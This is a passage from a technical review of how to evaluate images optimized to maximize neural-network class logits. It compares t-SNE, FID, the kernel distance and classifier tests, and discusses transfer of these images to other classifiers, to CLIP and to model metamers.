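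A pooled Δ can still be misleading. If half of the images are copies and the other half are farther away than any held-out photograph, Δ is exactly 0.5, the value expected for real images. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the images into regions and test each one separately. In a generator of handwritten digits, they found one region where the generated images were significantly too close to the training data and another where they were significantly too far away. For images optimized for class logits, the classes are the natural regions to use.

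### The plot of five dog breeds

A two-dimensional plot of embeddings seems to show how close an optimized image is to real images of its class. Görgün and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the penultimate-layer embeddings of photographs of five dog breeds alongside those of images optimized for the same breeds' logits. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Images from the Fourier-based methods collapsed onto a single point away from all five. DeepInversion images fell in the correct clusters, although people could hardly recognize a dog in them, and VITAL images fell in the cluster centres.

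How much this shows depends on how t-SNE works. For each point i, it converts distances into the probability that another point j is its neighbour:

P(j|i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points except i, and σᵢ adapts to how crowded the area around i is. The method then arranges the points on a page so that their neighbour relations there match these probabilities as closely as possible.

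Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the similarities t-SNE computes, because the extra factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. Suppose two photographs of the same breed are 1 apart and two of different breeds are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 109, or distances of about 10.0 and 10.4. The breeds are now barely distinct, but the plot can be exactly the same. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that nobody can infer from the plot how strongly the data are separated. The gap in the plot between the Fourier-based images and the dogs therefore can't show how far apart they are.

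t-SNE can also hide outliers. A point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however remote it is, so t-SNE draws it near other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a large plot, the gap between one point and all the others can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest, and in practice it seldom exceeds 0.2 times. They plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom were committing fraud. t-SNE mixed the fraudsters in with the other users, whereas principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variation, kept most of the fraudsters separate.

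A VITAL image inside the right cluster probably has photographs of the right breed as its nearest neighbours, but it could still be much farther from them than they are from one another. The Fourier-based images for five different breeds collapse to one point, which suggests that they resemble each other more than they resemble any dog, but the point doesn't show by how much.

In a second plot, Görgün and colleagues divided the training photographs of each of three classes into ten groups and made a VITAL image from the 50 photographs nearest to each group's centre. The resulting images were spread across each class. This is evidence that the images are varied, but again not that they are close to real photographs. To show closeness, the plot needs a table giving, for each breed, the nearest-neighbour distances of the optimized image, of held-out photographs of that breed and of photographs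 of the other four breeds, all measured in the original embedding.

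## How far is a set of optimized images from a set of photographs?

Measuring images one at a time can't show whether a set of them is as varied as photographs are. If a method returned the same realistic picture on each of 50 runs for the "tabby cat" logit, every copy would lie close to tabby photographs, but the set would have none of their variety. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to evaluate image generators, compares two whole sets of images. A lower value means that the sets are more alike.

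### The formula

To compute FID, a researcher runs both sets through a feature network, usually Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier for ImageNet. A late layer turns each image into 2,048 numbers, its features. For each set, the researcher then calculates the mean μ of every feature and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each feature and a measure of how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. With r for the real photographs and g for the generated images,

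FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the average photograph and the average generated image. The second compares how the two sets are spread out. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr(Σ_r) is the total variance of the photographs. The power ½ means a matrix square root, which gives Σ_r Σ_g when multiplied by itself. If both sets have the same covariance, this root is Σ_r and the second term is zero.

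With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature has mean 0 and deviation 1 in photographs, and mean 2 and deviation 0.5 in optimized images, FID is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. Multiplying every feature value by 10 turns this into 20² + 5² = 425, although the images are the same. FID values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same features.

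Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* that FID compares only means and covariances, which fully describe a normal distribution but not distributions in general. For example, a feature that is equally likely to be 1 or −1 has an FID of 0 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because the means and standard deviations match despite the distributions' different shapes.

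### Values with Inception features

Fel and colleagues calculated FID for the same 500 images per method and model that they used for the plausibility score. They took features from the last layer of Inception-v3 and compared the images with photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They cropped their images from 512 by 512 pixels to the central 299 by 299, which excluded about two thirds of each image's area from the calculation.

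| Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| Pixel optimization | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |

MACO has the lowest FID on every model, just as it had the lowest plausibility score, but by a much smaller margin. Its FID is 8%, 6% and 2% lower than Fourier's, whereas its plausibility score was 19% to 40% lower. On FlexiViT, pixel optimization has a slightly lower FID than Fourier. Without repeated runs or error bars, we can't tell whether gaps of 1% or 2% are real.

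All of these values are very high compared with those of image generators. Stein and colleagues measured FIDs between 2.80 and 17.24 for eleven generators trained on ImageNet. But they used 50,000 images per generator, which accounts for some of the difference.

### 500 images in 2,048 dimensions

Three points always lie in a plane, however many dimensions the space has. Similarly, 500 images can vary in at most 499 independent directions, so their covariance matrix has a rank of at most 499. With 2,048 features, that leaves at least 1,549 directions in which the set appears to have no variation. FID counts this missing variation as a difference from photographs, even if generating more images would reveal it. The same happens with a sample of 500 real photographs, so small samples bias FID upward.

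An idealized case shows how large the bias can be. Let photographs have 2,048 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution, and let the researcher know this distribution exactly. A random sample of photographs then has a true distance of 0, but its measured FID is well above that:

| Photographs in the sample | Average FID |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2,142 |
| 3,000 | 390 |
| 5,000 | 223 |
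| 50,000 | 21 |

Copies of a single image whose features are all exactly average have the right mean and no variance. Their FID is therefore the total variance of the photographs, 2,048, however many copies there are. With 500 images in each set, the copies get a lower (better) FID than real photographs do, but with 3,000 the real photographs get a much lower one. A small sample can thus reverse a ranking as well as inflate the values, because the bias depends on how varied the images are.

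In real networks many features are correlated, so a few directions account for much of the variance and the bias is smaller than in this example. As with the plausibility score, Fel and colleagues give no value for held-out photographs, so the size of the bias in their results is unknown.

Chong and Forsyth proposed a correction in 2020. Stein and colleagues apply it by calculating FID at 15 sample sizes between 5,000 and 50,000, fitting a straight line, and reading off the value for an infinite sample. In the idealized case, a line through the last two rows of the table, plotted against 1 divided by the sample size, gives an estimate of about −1, close to the true value of 0. Making enough images is difficult, however, because Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL needs roughly 40 seconds per image, so making 50,000 one after another would take about 23 days.

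The measured distance also depends on the number of photographs in the reference set. Most papers on ImageNet generators use all 1.3 million training photographs. Stein and colleagues used 50,000 and found that most FIDs rose slightly, but the ranking of the generators stayed the same.

### One image per class

Fel and colleagues describe FID as a comparison with photographs of the same category. However, each of their 500 images maximizes a different logit, which leaves one image per class, and a single image x has no covariance. Setting Σ_g to zero gives

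FID = ‖μ_r − x‖² + Tr(Σ_r)

The second term is the same for every image, so a per-class FID would only measure the squared distance to the centre of the class. To use the covariance of the optimized images, the researcher has to pool the classes.

Pooling discards information about which image was made for which logit. If a method produced a perfect lorry for the "tabby cat" logit and a perfect tabby for the "lorry" logit, swapping the two images would correct both mistakes without changing the FID, because the set would contain the same images. A low pooled FID can therefore show that a set of images resembles ImageNet as a whole, but not that any image depicts what its unit responds to.

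### The same images measured with two networks

Görgün and colleagues compared MACO and Fourier with DeepInversion and their own method, VITAL, which matches activations in reference photographs. They made three images per class, or 3,000 for each method and model. The supplement lists results with both the visualized model's features and ResNet50's, and shows that the values in the main paper use the visualized model's. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the features to ResNet50 in one place and to the visualized model in another. In the table below, the first number in each cell uses the visualized model's features and the second uses ResNet50's.

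| Visualized model | MACO | Fourier | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 360.74 / 360.74 | 422.44 / 422.44 | 35.76 / 35.76 | 58.79 / 58.79 |
| ConvNeXt | 62.55 / 369.64 | 59.60 / 453.91 | – | 3.92 / 88.63 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.80 / 418.60 | 1.63 / 409.89 | 0.20 / 93.26 | 0.27 / 79.40 |
| ViT-L-16 | 946.96 / 371.54 | 990.51 / 447.56 | – | 126.29 / 128.02 |
| ViT-L-32 | 2318.90 / 280.77 | 1983.09 / 331.86 | – | 147.33 / 174.31 |

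The main paper's FID values range from 0.20 to 2318.90, but we can learn little about the images from this range. MACO's images for DenseNet121 have an FID of 1.80 with DenseNet121's features and 418.60 with ResNet50's. As in the one-feature example, the FID depends mostly on the scale of the activations.

The choice of features also changes how the methods rank. With each model's own features, Fourier is ahead of MACO on three of the five models (ConvNeXt, DenseNet121 and ViT-L-32). With ResNet50's features, it is ahead only on DenseNet121. DeepInversion and VITAL also swap places on DenseNet121. A model's own features are more relevant if the question is whether that model represents the images as it represents photographs, but the search has manipulated those features, which is a reason to use ResNet50's instead.

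Görgün and colleagues describe VITAL's lead in FID as more than tenfold, while acknowledging that FID is aligned with VITAL's objective. When FID is computed with the models' own features, the better of MACO and Fourier has between 6 and 15 times VITAL's FID, and the ratio exceeds ten on two models. With ResNet50's features, the ratios fall to between 1.6 and 6. VITAL remains clearly ahead on models whose images it never matched to ResNet50's activations, so its lead doesn't come entirely from measuring what it optimized, though part of it probably does.

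Settings can affect FID as much as the choice of method does. When Görgün and colleagues raised the resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels a side, MACO's FID on ResNet50 rose from 360.74 to 494.57 and Fourier's from 422.44 to 430.58, which reversed their order, though they found the larger images easier to read. Optimizing DeepInversion images one at a time instead of in batches of 64 raised the FID from 35.76 to 123.77. Reducing VITAL's reference photographs from 50 to 5 per image lowered its FID from 58.79 to 40.30, even though another model recognized fewer of the resulting images. This is possibly because averaging over fewer photographs makes the images more varied, which lowers FID. Corrupting the reference photographs raised VITAL's FID to as much as 113.30.

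The supplement also covers Plug-In Inversion, a method by Ghiasi and colleagues that relies on random changes to the image during the search. Its FIDs range from 1.23 to 537.32 when computed with the models' own features, but only from 241.54 to 405.50 with ResNet50's. On a ResNet50 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, VITAL has an FID of 0.55 and Fourier has an FID of 34.87.

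None of these numbers can be compared with those of Fel and colleagues. MACO scores 241.68 on one vision transformer in their paper and 946.96 on a different one in the main results of Görgün and colleagues, but the two measurements also use different feature networks, numbers of images and image sizes. Even the ResNet50 column isn't comparable, because ResNet50's features differ from Inception's.

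### Human judgment and other features

If FID measures realism well, people should find it harder to tell generated images from photographs when the FID is low. Stein and colleagues tested this with 41 image generators, more than 1,000 paid participants and 207,000 responses. In each trial, a participant saw either a generated image or a training photograph and judged whether it was real. The researchers measured the realism of each generator's images by the share of wrong answers, called the human error rate.

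The generators covered four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedrooms and faces. CIFAR-10 was the only one where any common measure based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate. People found images from diffusion models the most convincing on every dataset except faces, where several types of generator tied. FID often ranked GANs, an older type of generator, above diffusion models.

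Inception seems to be the main reason the distance disagrees with human judgment. Stein and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions that influence the distance, and found that these regions corresponded to the ImageNet class that Inception predicted. In portraits, the regions were usually outside the face, and in bedrooms they covered a single object. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million images without class labels, largely restored the agreement with human judgment. A large version of CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, also did much better than Inception, but a small version did not.

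FID also combines realism with variety, and one can improve while the other gets worse. When the diffusion model DiT used stronger guidance, people found its images more realistic, but the images varied less within each class and FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24. Stein and colleagues concluded, however, that differences in variety could not explain the overall disagreement between FID and human judgments.

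These findings justify reporting DINOv2 features for optimized images, but don't show that the resulting ranking would be right. The study compared generators whose images can pass for photographs. Few people would mistake a typical Fourier image for a photograph, so the human error rate would be near zero for many feature visualization methods and would be of little use for ranking them. DINOv2 does have a likely advantage over Inception, which learned the same 1,000 classes as most of the classifiers under study and so may also be affected by patterns that exploit one of them.

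Better features don't remove the small-sample bias. The kernel distance, which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced in 2018, does:

KD = mean k(g, g′) + mean k(r, r′) − 2 × mean k(g, r)

The function k measures how similar two images' features are. The first mean covers all pairs of different generated images, the second all pairs of different photographs, and the third all mixed pairs. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three means are equal on average, so the estimated distance averages 0 at any sample size. A single estimate can still be above or below 0 by chance.

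The kernel distance leaves out each image's product with itself, which removes the bias expected from sampling noise. For example, take one feature, let k be the product of two values, and compare generated images with values 1 and 3 to photographs with values −1 and 1. The set means are 2 and 0, so the squared difference is 4, while the kernel distance is 3 + (−1) − 2 × 0 = 2. Stein and colleagues use a cubic polynomial for k, which also compares averages of products of two and three features.

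In one comparison with 50,000 images per generator, FID, its extrapolated version and the kernel distance ranked the generators in essentially the same order. The kernel distance should be most useful for sets of 500 or 3,000 images, but neither Fel and colleagues nor Görgün and colleagues report it.

### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A more direct approach is to train a classifier to distinguish optimized images from photographs and measure its accuracy on images it has not seen. If the sets are indistinguishable, accuracy stays at chance. Unlike FID, this measure doesn't depend on the scale of the features. In the one-feature example with an FID of 4.25, the best simple rule labels an image as optimized if its feature exceeds 1.17, and is 92% accurate when both kinds of image are equally common. Multiplying the features by 10 raises the FID to 425 and moves the threshold to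 11.7, but the accuracy is still 92%.

Geirhos and colleagues trained such a classifier on 1,281,167 ImageNet photographs and 472,500 synthetic images. They generated the synthetic images by running the method of Olah and colleagues 35 times for each of the 1,000 output units of Inception V1 and saving 15 images from every run. For testing, they set aside a tenth of the synthetic images, all from units not used in training. The classifier had only six convolutional layers of 16 channels each, but it correctly classified 99.49% of the test images (99.66% of the photographs and 99.31% of the synthetic images).

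This is strong evidence that the two sets barely overlap, and that the difference carries over to units the classifier wasn't trained on. But the task was easier than it sounds, because the 15 images from each run included intermediate steps, spaced so that early images, which are still close to random noise, were over-represented. The result does not separate finished images from unfinished ones, and it applies to one method on one network.

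High accuracy also doesn't show what the difference is. A classifier could identify every optimized image from a faint grid that has no effect on the unit under study. Once accuracy is close to 100%, it also can't rank methods, because images that are just different enough to detect score about the same as images that are very different. FID continues to grow with the distance, so the two measures complement each other.

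### Why a learned prior lowers FID

Fel and colleagues left methods with a learned prior out of their FID comparison too. Such a prior can lower FID regardless of what a unit responds to, as the idealized photographs with 2,048 independent features show. Suppose a unit responds only to the first feature, and two methods each make a large set of images in which that feature always equals 5. The feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in photographs, so it contributes 5² + 1² = 26 to each set's FID.

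The first method has no prior and leaves the other 2,047 features at 0. Each of them lacks the natural variance of 1 and so adds 1 to the FID, which comes to 2,073 in total. The second method uses a generator that varies the other features as they vary in photographs, so they add nothing and the total stays at 26. Both sets contain the same information about the unit. The difference of 2,047 is entirely due to the generator, and it would be the same if the unit had responded to any other feature. A generator that returned random natural images, regardless of the unit, would have an even lower FID of 0.

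The benefit depends on how closely the generator's training images resemble the reference photographs. A generator trained on paintings might raise the FID, while one that copies its training photographs could get an almost perfect score. FID can't detect copying, and the test by Meehan and colleagues may be less reliable at detecting it than it seems. Stein and colleagues ran a version of that test on generators for CIFAR-10. When they replaced the training photographs with others that the generators hadn't been trained on, and so couldn't have copied, the scores hardly changed. They concluded that the test mainly responds to a loss of variety, and recommended searching directly for near-identical pairs.

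*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares FIDs for optimized images from two systems that both use a learned prior. The paper's own system, Vis-Lens, edits the CLIP features of a photograph and passes them to Stable Diffusion, which generates an image meant to raise or lower the activity of a chosen region of the human brain. Across seven regions, its FIDs range from 137 to 178, against 189 to 256 for an earlier system, BrainACTIV, and are lower in every region. Both systems use the same frozen diffusion model, so the gap reflects how they edit the features, not the benefit of having a prior. Zhao and colleagues also apply Vis-Lens to units in artificial networks but give no FIDs for those images.

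The procedure is limited by its small samples and by pooling. Each FID compares 2,000 generated images with 1,000 photographs, each counted twice to match the number of generated images. Counting them twice adds no variation, so the covariance of the photographs still has a rank of at most 999. Half of the generated images are meant to raise the region's activity and half to lower it, so the pooled value can't be used to tell whether the images meant to raise it are any more realistic than before.

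## Do the source model and other models recognize the image?

Even the source model often fails to recognize the image. Görgün and colleagues ran each class image through the network it was made for and counted how often the intended class got the highest logit. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 29.43% of MACO images and 21.30% of Fourier images, although both methods work by raising that class's logit. It assigned the intended class to 99.90% of VITAL images and 100% of DeepInversion images.

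### How a logit can rise without becoming the highest

An optimizer that raises one logit also changes the other 999. Let g_c be the list of derivatives of the target logit S_c with respect to the pixel values, and let g_k be the same list for a rival class. A small step of size η along g_c changes the two logits by

ΔS_c ≈ η (g_c · g_c) and ΔS_k ≈ η (g_k · g_c)

The rival's logit rises faster than the target's if g_k · g_c is larger than g_c · g_c. This requires g_k to point in a similar direction to g_c and to be longer, which means that the rival's logit is more sensitive to the pixels. Suppose g_k is 1.5 times as long as g_c and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The rival's logit then gains 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 for every 1 that the target's gains. If both logits start at 0 and these rates hold, the rival's reaches 12 when the target's reaches 10. If these are the only two classes,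 the target's probability falls from 50% to 12%.

A search that maximizes the probability of a class avoids this problem because it also suppresses competing classes. DeepInversion's classification loss has this effect, so its score of 100% is unsurprising.

ResNet50 fails to recognize one MACO image optimized for its own "Maltese dog" logit, giving it a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and a 20% probability of being a coral reef. It gives a photograph of a Maltese a 98% probability of being the right breed. The terrier prediction is understandable because the two breeds share many features. An image of long silky hair could faithfully show what raises the Maltese logit without distinguishing the two breeds. The coral reef prediction is harder to explain this way. Görgün and colleagues conclude that such images contain irrelevant features that mislead the model.

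Recognition by the source model proves little, because the noise-like "bell pepper" image from Nguyen and colleagues is recognized too. Source-model accuracy is most useful for finding failed searches, and it is more informative when the researcher also reports which class scored highest and by how much.

### Transfer to six other classifiers

The transferability score applies the same test to classifiers that played no part in the search. For N optimized images and M other classifiers, it is

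T = (1 / MN) × the number of pairs (image i, classifier m) for which m gives its highest logit to the intended class of i

Fel and colleagues computed the score separately for six classifiers, using the same 500 images per method and source model as for their other two scores. Each cell lists the percentage for MACO first, then for Fourier.

| Classifier | FlexiViT images | ViT images | ResNetV2 images |
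|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| ConvNeXt | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |
| Average | 81 / 40 | 64 / 40 | 91 / 38 |

MACO scores higher in all 18 comparisons, by 11 to 70 percentage points. With 500 images, random variation typically shifts a percentage by about 2 points, so even the smallest gap is probably real. The Fourier scores are also far above chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes. Fourier images that other classifiers recognize 40% of the time can't consist only of patterns peculiar to the source model.

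The choice of classifiers strongly affects the score. Averaged over the three source models, Xception recognizes 62% of Fourier images and EfficientNet only 24%, whereas the averages for the source models differ by just 2 points. Testing only on Xception and ConvNeXt would give a much higher transferability score for the same images. Fel and colleagues give no scores for photographs of the same 500 classes, so it is unclear how many of the errors come from the classifiers themselves.

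### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Oddly, six classifiers that weren't used to make the MACO images recognize most of them in Fel and colleagues' paper, while the source model recognizes only a minority of the MACO images in the other paper. The two results can't be compared directly because Fel and colleagues don't report how often the source model recognizes its own images. The papers' procedures also differ in several ways.

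The source models differ, and own-model accuracy varies widely between models. For MACO, Görgün and colleagues found 9.20% on DenseNet121 and 66.07% on ConvNeXt. Image size also differs. Fel and colleagues made images of 512 by 512 pixels, whereas Görgün and colleagues used 224 by 224 for their main results. When Görgün and colleagues increased the size to 1,024 by 1,024, MACO's accuracy fell from 29.43% to 2.10% on ResNet50 and from 66.07% to 21.07% on ConvNeXt. The effect of 512 by 512 images on own-model accuracy remains unknown.

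The two papers also ran the Fourier baseline differently. Fel and colleagues applied ten kinds of random transformation during the search, as the original software does, while Görgün and colleagues applied only the two that MACO uses, added noise and random crops. The crops cover a quarter of the image on average, so the network mostly receives enlarged fragments during the search and may respond differently to the whole image. But cropping can't fully explain MACO's low accuracy, because Fel and colleagues used the same crops for MACO and got high transfer.

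The most likely explanation is that the two groups' MACO images differ in quality because of the models, image size or software details. Testing one shared set of images on the source model and the six other classifiers would settle this. Until then, neither 91% nor 29% should count as a general property of MACO.

### Recognition by CLIP

ImageNet classifiers learn from the same photographs and labels, so Görgün and colleagues also tested their images on CLIP, which learned from images and captions. They inserted each class name into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a {label}", ran the phrases through CLIP's text encoder and averaged the results to get one embedding per class. CLIP assigned each image to the class whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot recognition because CLIP gets no training on the task.

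In the table below, the first number is the source model's accuracy and the second is CLIP's, both in percent. The photographs are limited to correctly classified ones.

| Source model | MACO | Fourier | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs (CLIP only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.43 / 12.87 | 21.30 / 6.73 | 100 / 29.90 | 99.90 / 66.62 | 69.11 |
| ConvNeXt | 66.07 / 7.20 | 60.07 / 2.77 | – | 99.97 / 63.53 | 65.66 |
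| DenseNet121 | 9.20 / 9.33 | 15.53 / 4.87 | 100 / 10.00 | 99.93 / 58.70 | 70.64 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.33 / 3.93 | 25.30 / 1.67 | – | 99.80 / 68.17 | 64.78 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.87 / 17.53 | 17.03 / 10.30 | – | 89.60 / 55.97 | 65.83 |

The source model's accuracy often differs from CLIP's, so a high score on the source model doesn't predict that a very different model will recognize the same class. DenseNet121 recognizes every DeepInversion image made for it, but CLIP recognizes only one in ten. ConvNeXt recognizes far more of its own MACO images than ViT-L-32 does of its own, yet CLIP recognizes fewer of ConvNeXt's.

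On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognizes 3.4 points more VITAL images than photographs. With three images for each of 1,000 classes, this gap is probably more than chance, but it doesn't mean that the VITAL images are more realistic. A photograph of a cat may also contain a sofa or a window, and CLIP may label it as one of those instead. VITAL matches the averaged activations of 50 photographs of the class, which should keep what they share and lose much of what is particular to each. The result may be closer to a stereotype than to any real example, so the score for photographs is a useful reference point but not an upper limit.

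The reference photographs also complicate the comparison between methods. For a class logit, VITAL takes random photographs with that label and matches their activations in layers before the output. Suppose someone swapped the output weights for "tabby cat" and "lorry", so that the "tabby cat" logit responded to lorries. MACO would produce a lorry for that logit. VITAL would still produce a cat, because the photographs and the earlier layers haven't changed, and the image would count as correct under CLIP. The source model would label it "lorry", so own-model accuracy would reveal the mistake. VITAL's high accuracy on the source models rules out errors this large, but some of its lead on CLIP may come from the labelled photographs rather than from information the search obtained about the logit.

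### Can an image transfer without being faithful?

Transfer is limited evidence of fidelity because models trained on the same data can share quirks as well as the ability to recognize objects. Adversarial examples show this. They are photographs with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many of them also fool classifiers with a different architecture.

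Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst small change to every image. A useful feature that is non-robust helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the image can reverse it.

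"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether features that people can't see help a classifier, using a training set that looks mislabelled. The researchers changed each image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When they chose the new classes at random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training. In a harder version, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%. The invisible changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs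 and help to classify them.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the harder dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This supports the view that adversarial examples transfer because models learn the same brittle features.

An optimized image can therefore transfer without showing anything a person would recognize as the class. Such an image is still faithful, though hard to read, if its pattern occurs in photographs and the model uses it there. Ilyas and colleagues go further and argue that the priors used to make visualizations readable hide features that matter to the model. But an image can also transfer because two models respond alike to a pattern that never occurs in photographs, and then it is unfaithful. The relabelling experiment doesn't show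 how often this happens with optimized images, because it used small changes to real photographs, whereas feature visualization usually starts from noise and can change every pixel by any amount.

Some evidence favours transfer as a test. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial changes that don't transfer and found that a classifier couldn't learn anything useful from them. Transfer is also a strict test for class images, because the other model must choose one particular class, not just any wrong one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) notes that adversarial examples aimed at a particular class are typically much harder to transfer.

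### Can an image be faithful without transferring?

A feature that only one model uses is still part of how that model works. For example, if an image faithfully shows what the imaginary classifier that detects cats by a watermark responds to, a classifier trained on other photographs shouldn't label it a cat.

Experimental evidence comes from model metamers, images that each differ from a photograph but cause nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by starting from noise and changing the pixels until the activations matched. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of natural images match each other, and the model gave the metamer and the photograph the same class.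 In a network where each layer depends only on the one before, a match at one layer carries over to all later ones.

Feather and colleagues tested whether people and other models could recognize the metamers. People had to choose among 16 categories. Early-layer metamers looked like the original photographs. Metamers from the last layers of standard networks often looked like noise, and people's accuracy on them was close to chance for all ten networks in the main comparisons. Other models also generally failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers of various vision models, the metamers that other models recognized were largely the ones that people recognized.

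An image can match a photograph almost perfectly in a model's late layers and still fail to transfer to other models. Feather and colleagues attribute this to idiosyncratic invariances, meaning changes to an image that don't affect one model's responses but do affect those of others. An optimized image may therefore fail to transfer for two different reasons. It may show a feature that only the source model uses, or it may show an ordinary feature, such as whiskers, buried in noise that affects other models but not the source model. The transferability score is low in both cases, but the visible feature is peculiar to the source model only in the first.

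The second cause also suggests that MACO may outperform Fourier without depicting the source model's features any better. Fixing the strength of the high-frequency waves may just remove noise that confuses other classifiers. Feather and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a smoothness penalty to the search for metamers of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. People recognized the smoother images more often, although not as often as photographs. Feather and colleagues normally leave out such penalties because the penalties hide the differences they are testing for.

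The source model's training affects transfer too. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for people and other models to recognize, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports that adversarial examples made on robust classifiers transfer better. A fair comparison of visualization methods therefore has to use the same source models for each method.

### Optimizing for several models

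If idiosyncratic invariances prevent transfer, optimizing one image for several models at once should help, because noise that has no effect on one model will affect the others. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with sets of up to four networks, switching networks every ten steps over a total of 40,000 steps. They then tested the metamers on around 25 other models. For late layers, average recognition was 0.419, whereas most earlier experiments had given less than 0.2. The results varied widely, with a spread of 0.237 around that average.

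Sets of convolutional networks, both standard and robust, produced late-layer metamers that other models recognized well. Sets of robust transformers produced natural-looking images that other models recognized poorly. Recognition by other models therefore has to be tested directly, not inferred from how natural the images look. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers may preserve overall texture but lose fine details that other models need, but they didn't test this explanation.

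An image optimized for four models is also less informative about any one of them, because the search favours what the models share and may remove the peculiarity a researcher wants to find. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* by making a separate image for each model. They trained one sparse autoencoder on three vision models, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, so that each of its features has a counterpart in all three. They then used MACO to maximize the same feature in each model. For simple patterns, the DINOv2 images showed the feature at a larger scale than the others did. For a feature that responds to brown grass, some models' images also contained birds.

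They also measured how evenly a feature is shared, using photographs only. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three models' shares of all the times the feature is active, its firing entropy is

FE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

FE is 1 if the feature is active equally often in all three models, 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features were at the maximum, and a second group clustered around 0.6. A few were active only in DINOv2, including features for lines converging toward a vanishing point and for scenes viewed at an angle.

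Real photographs activate these DINOv2 features, so the features are not artifacts of a search. A faithful image of one of them should activate DINOv2 but not SigLIP or ViT, so strong transfer would be suspicious, whereas poor transfer would be suspicious for a feature that all three models share. Researchers should therefore first measure how much the models agree on photographs, then check whether an optimized image transfers as much as that agreement predicts. Class logits are the easiest case because classifiers trained on the same labels should agree on most photographs.

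A larger experiment shows how much transfer depends on which models are paired. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) used 80 pretrained networks from 15 architecture families to predict human brain responses. The study made 9,000 metamers, each optimized for all the networks in one family, and tested them on every family. The score is 0 when the metamer and the original image produce identical predictions, and −1 when the predictions differ as much as they typically do for two unrelated photographs. The average was −0.087 within a family and −0.413 across families. The within-family average overstates how well metamers transfer, because they were optimized for the same networks they were tested on.

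Transfer also depended on direction. Family B could recognize metamers from family A well even when family A did not recognize those from family B. Most of this asymmetry came from how well each family's metamers transferred in general and how readily each family recognized metamers from any source. Similarly, Xception recognizes more Fourier images than EfficientNet does, whatever the source. A matrix of source and test models is therefore more informative than a single average, because it lets a researcher distinguish images that transfer well from a test model that readily recognizes images from any source.

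### Transfer between people's brains

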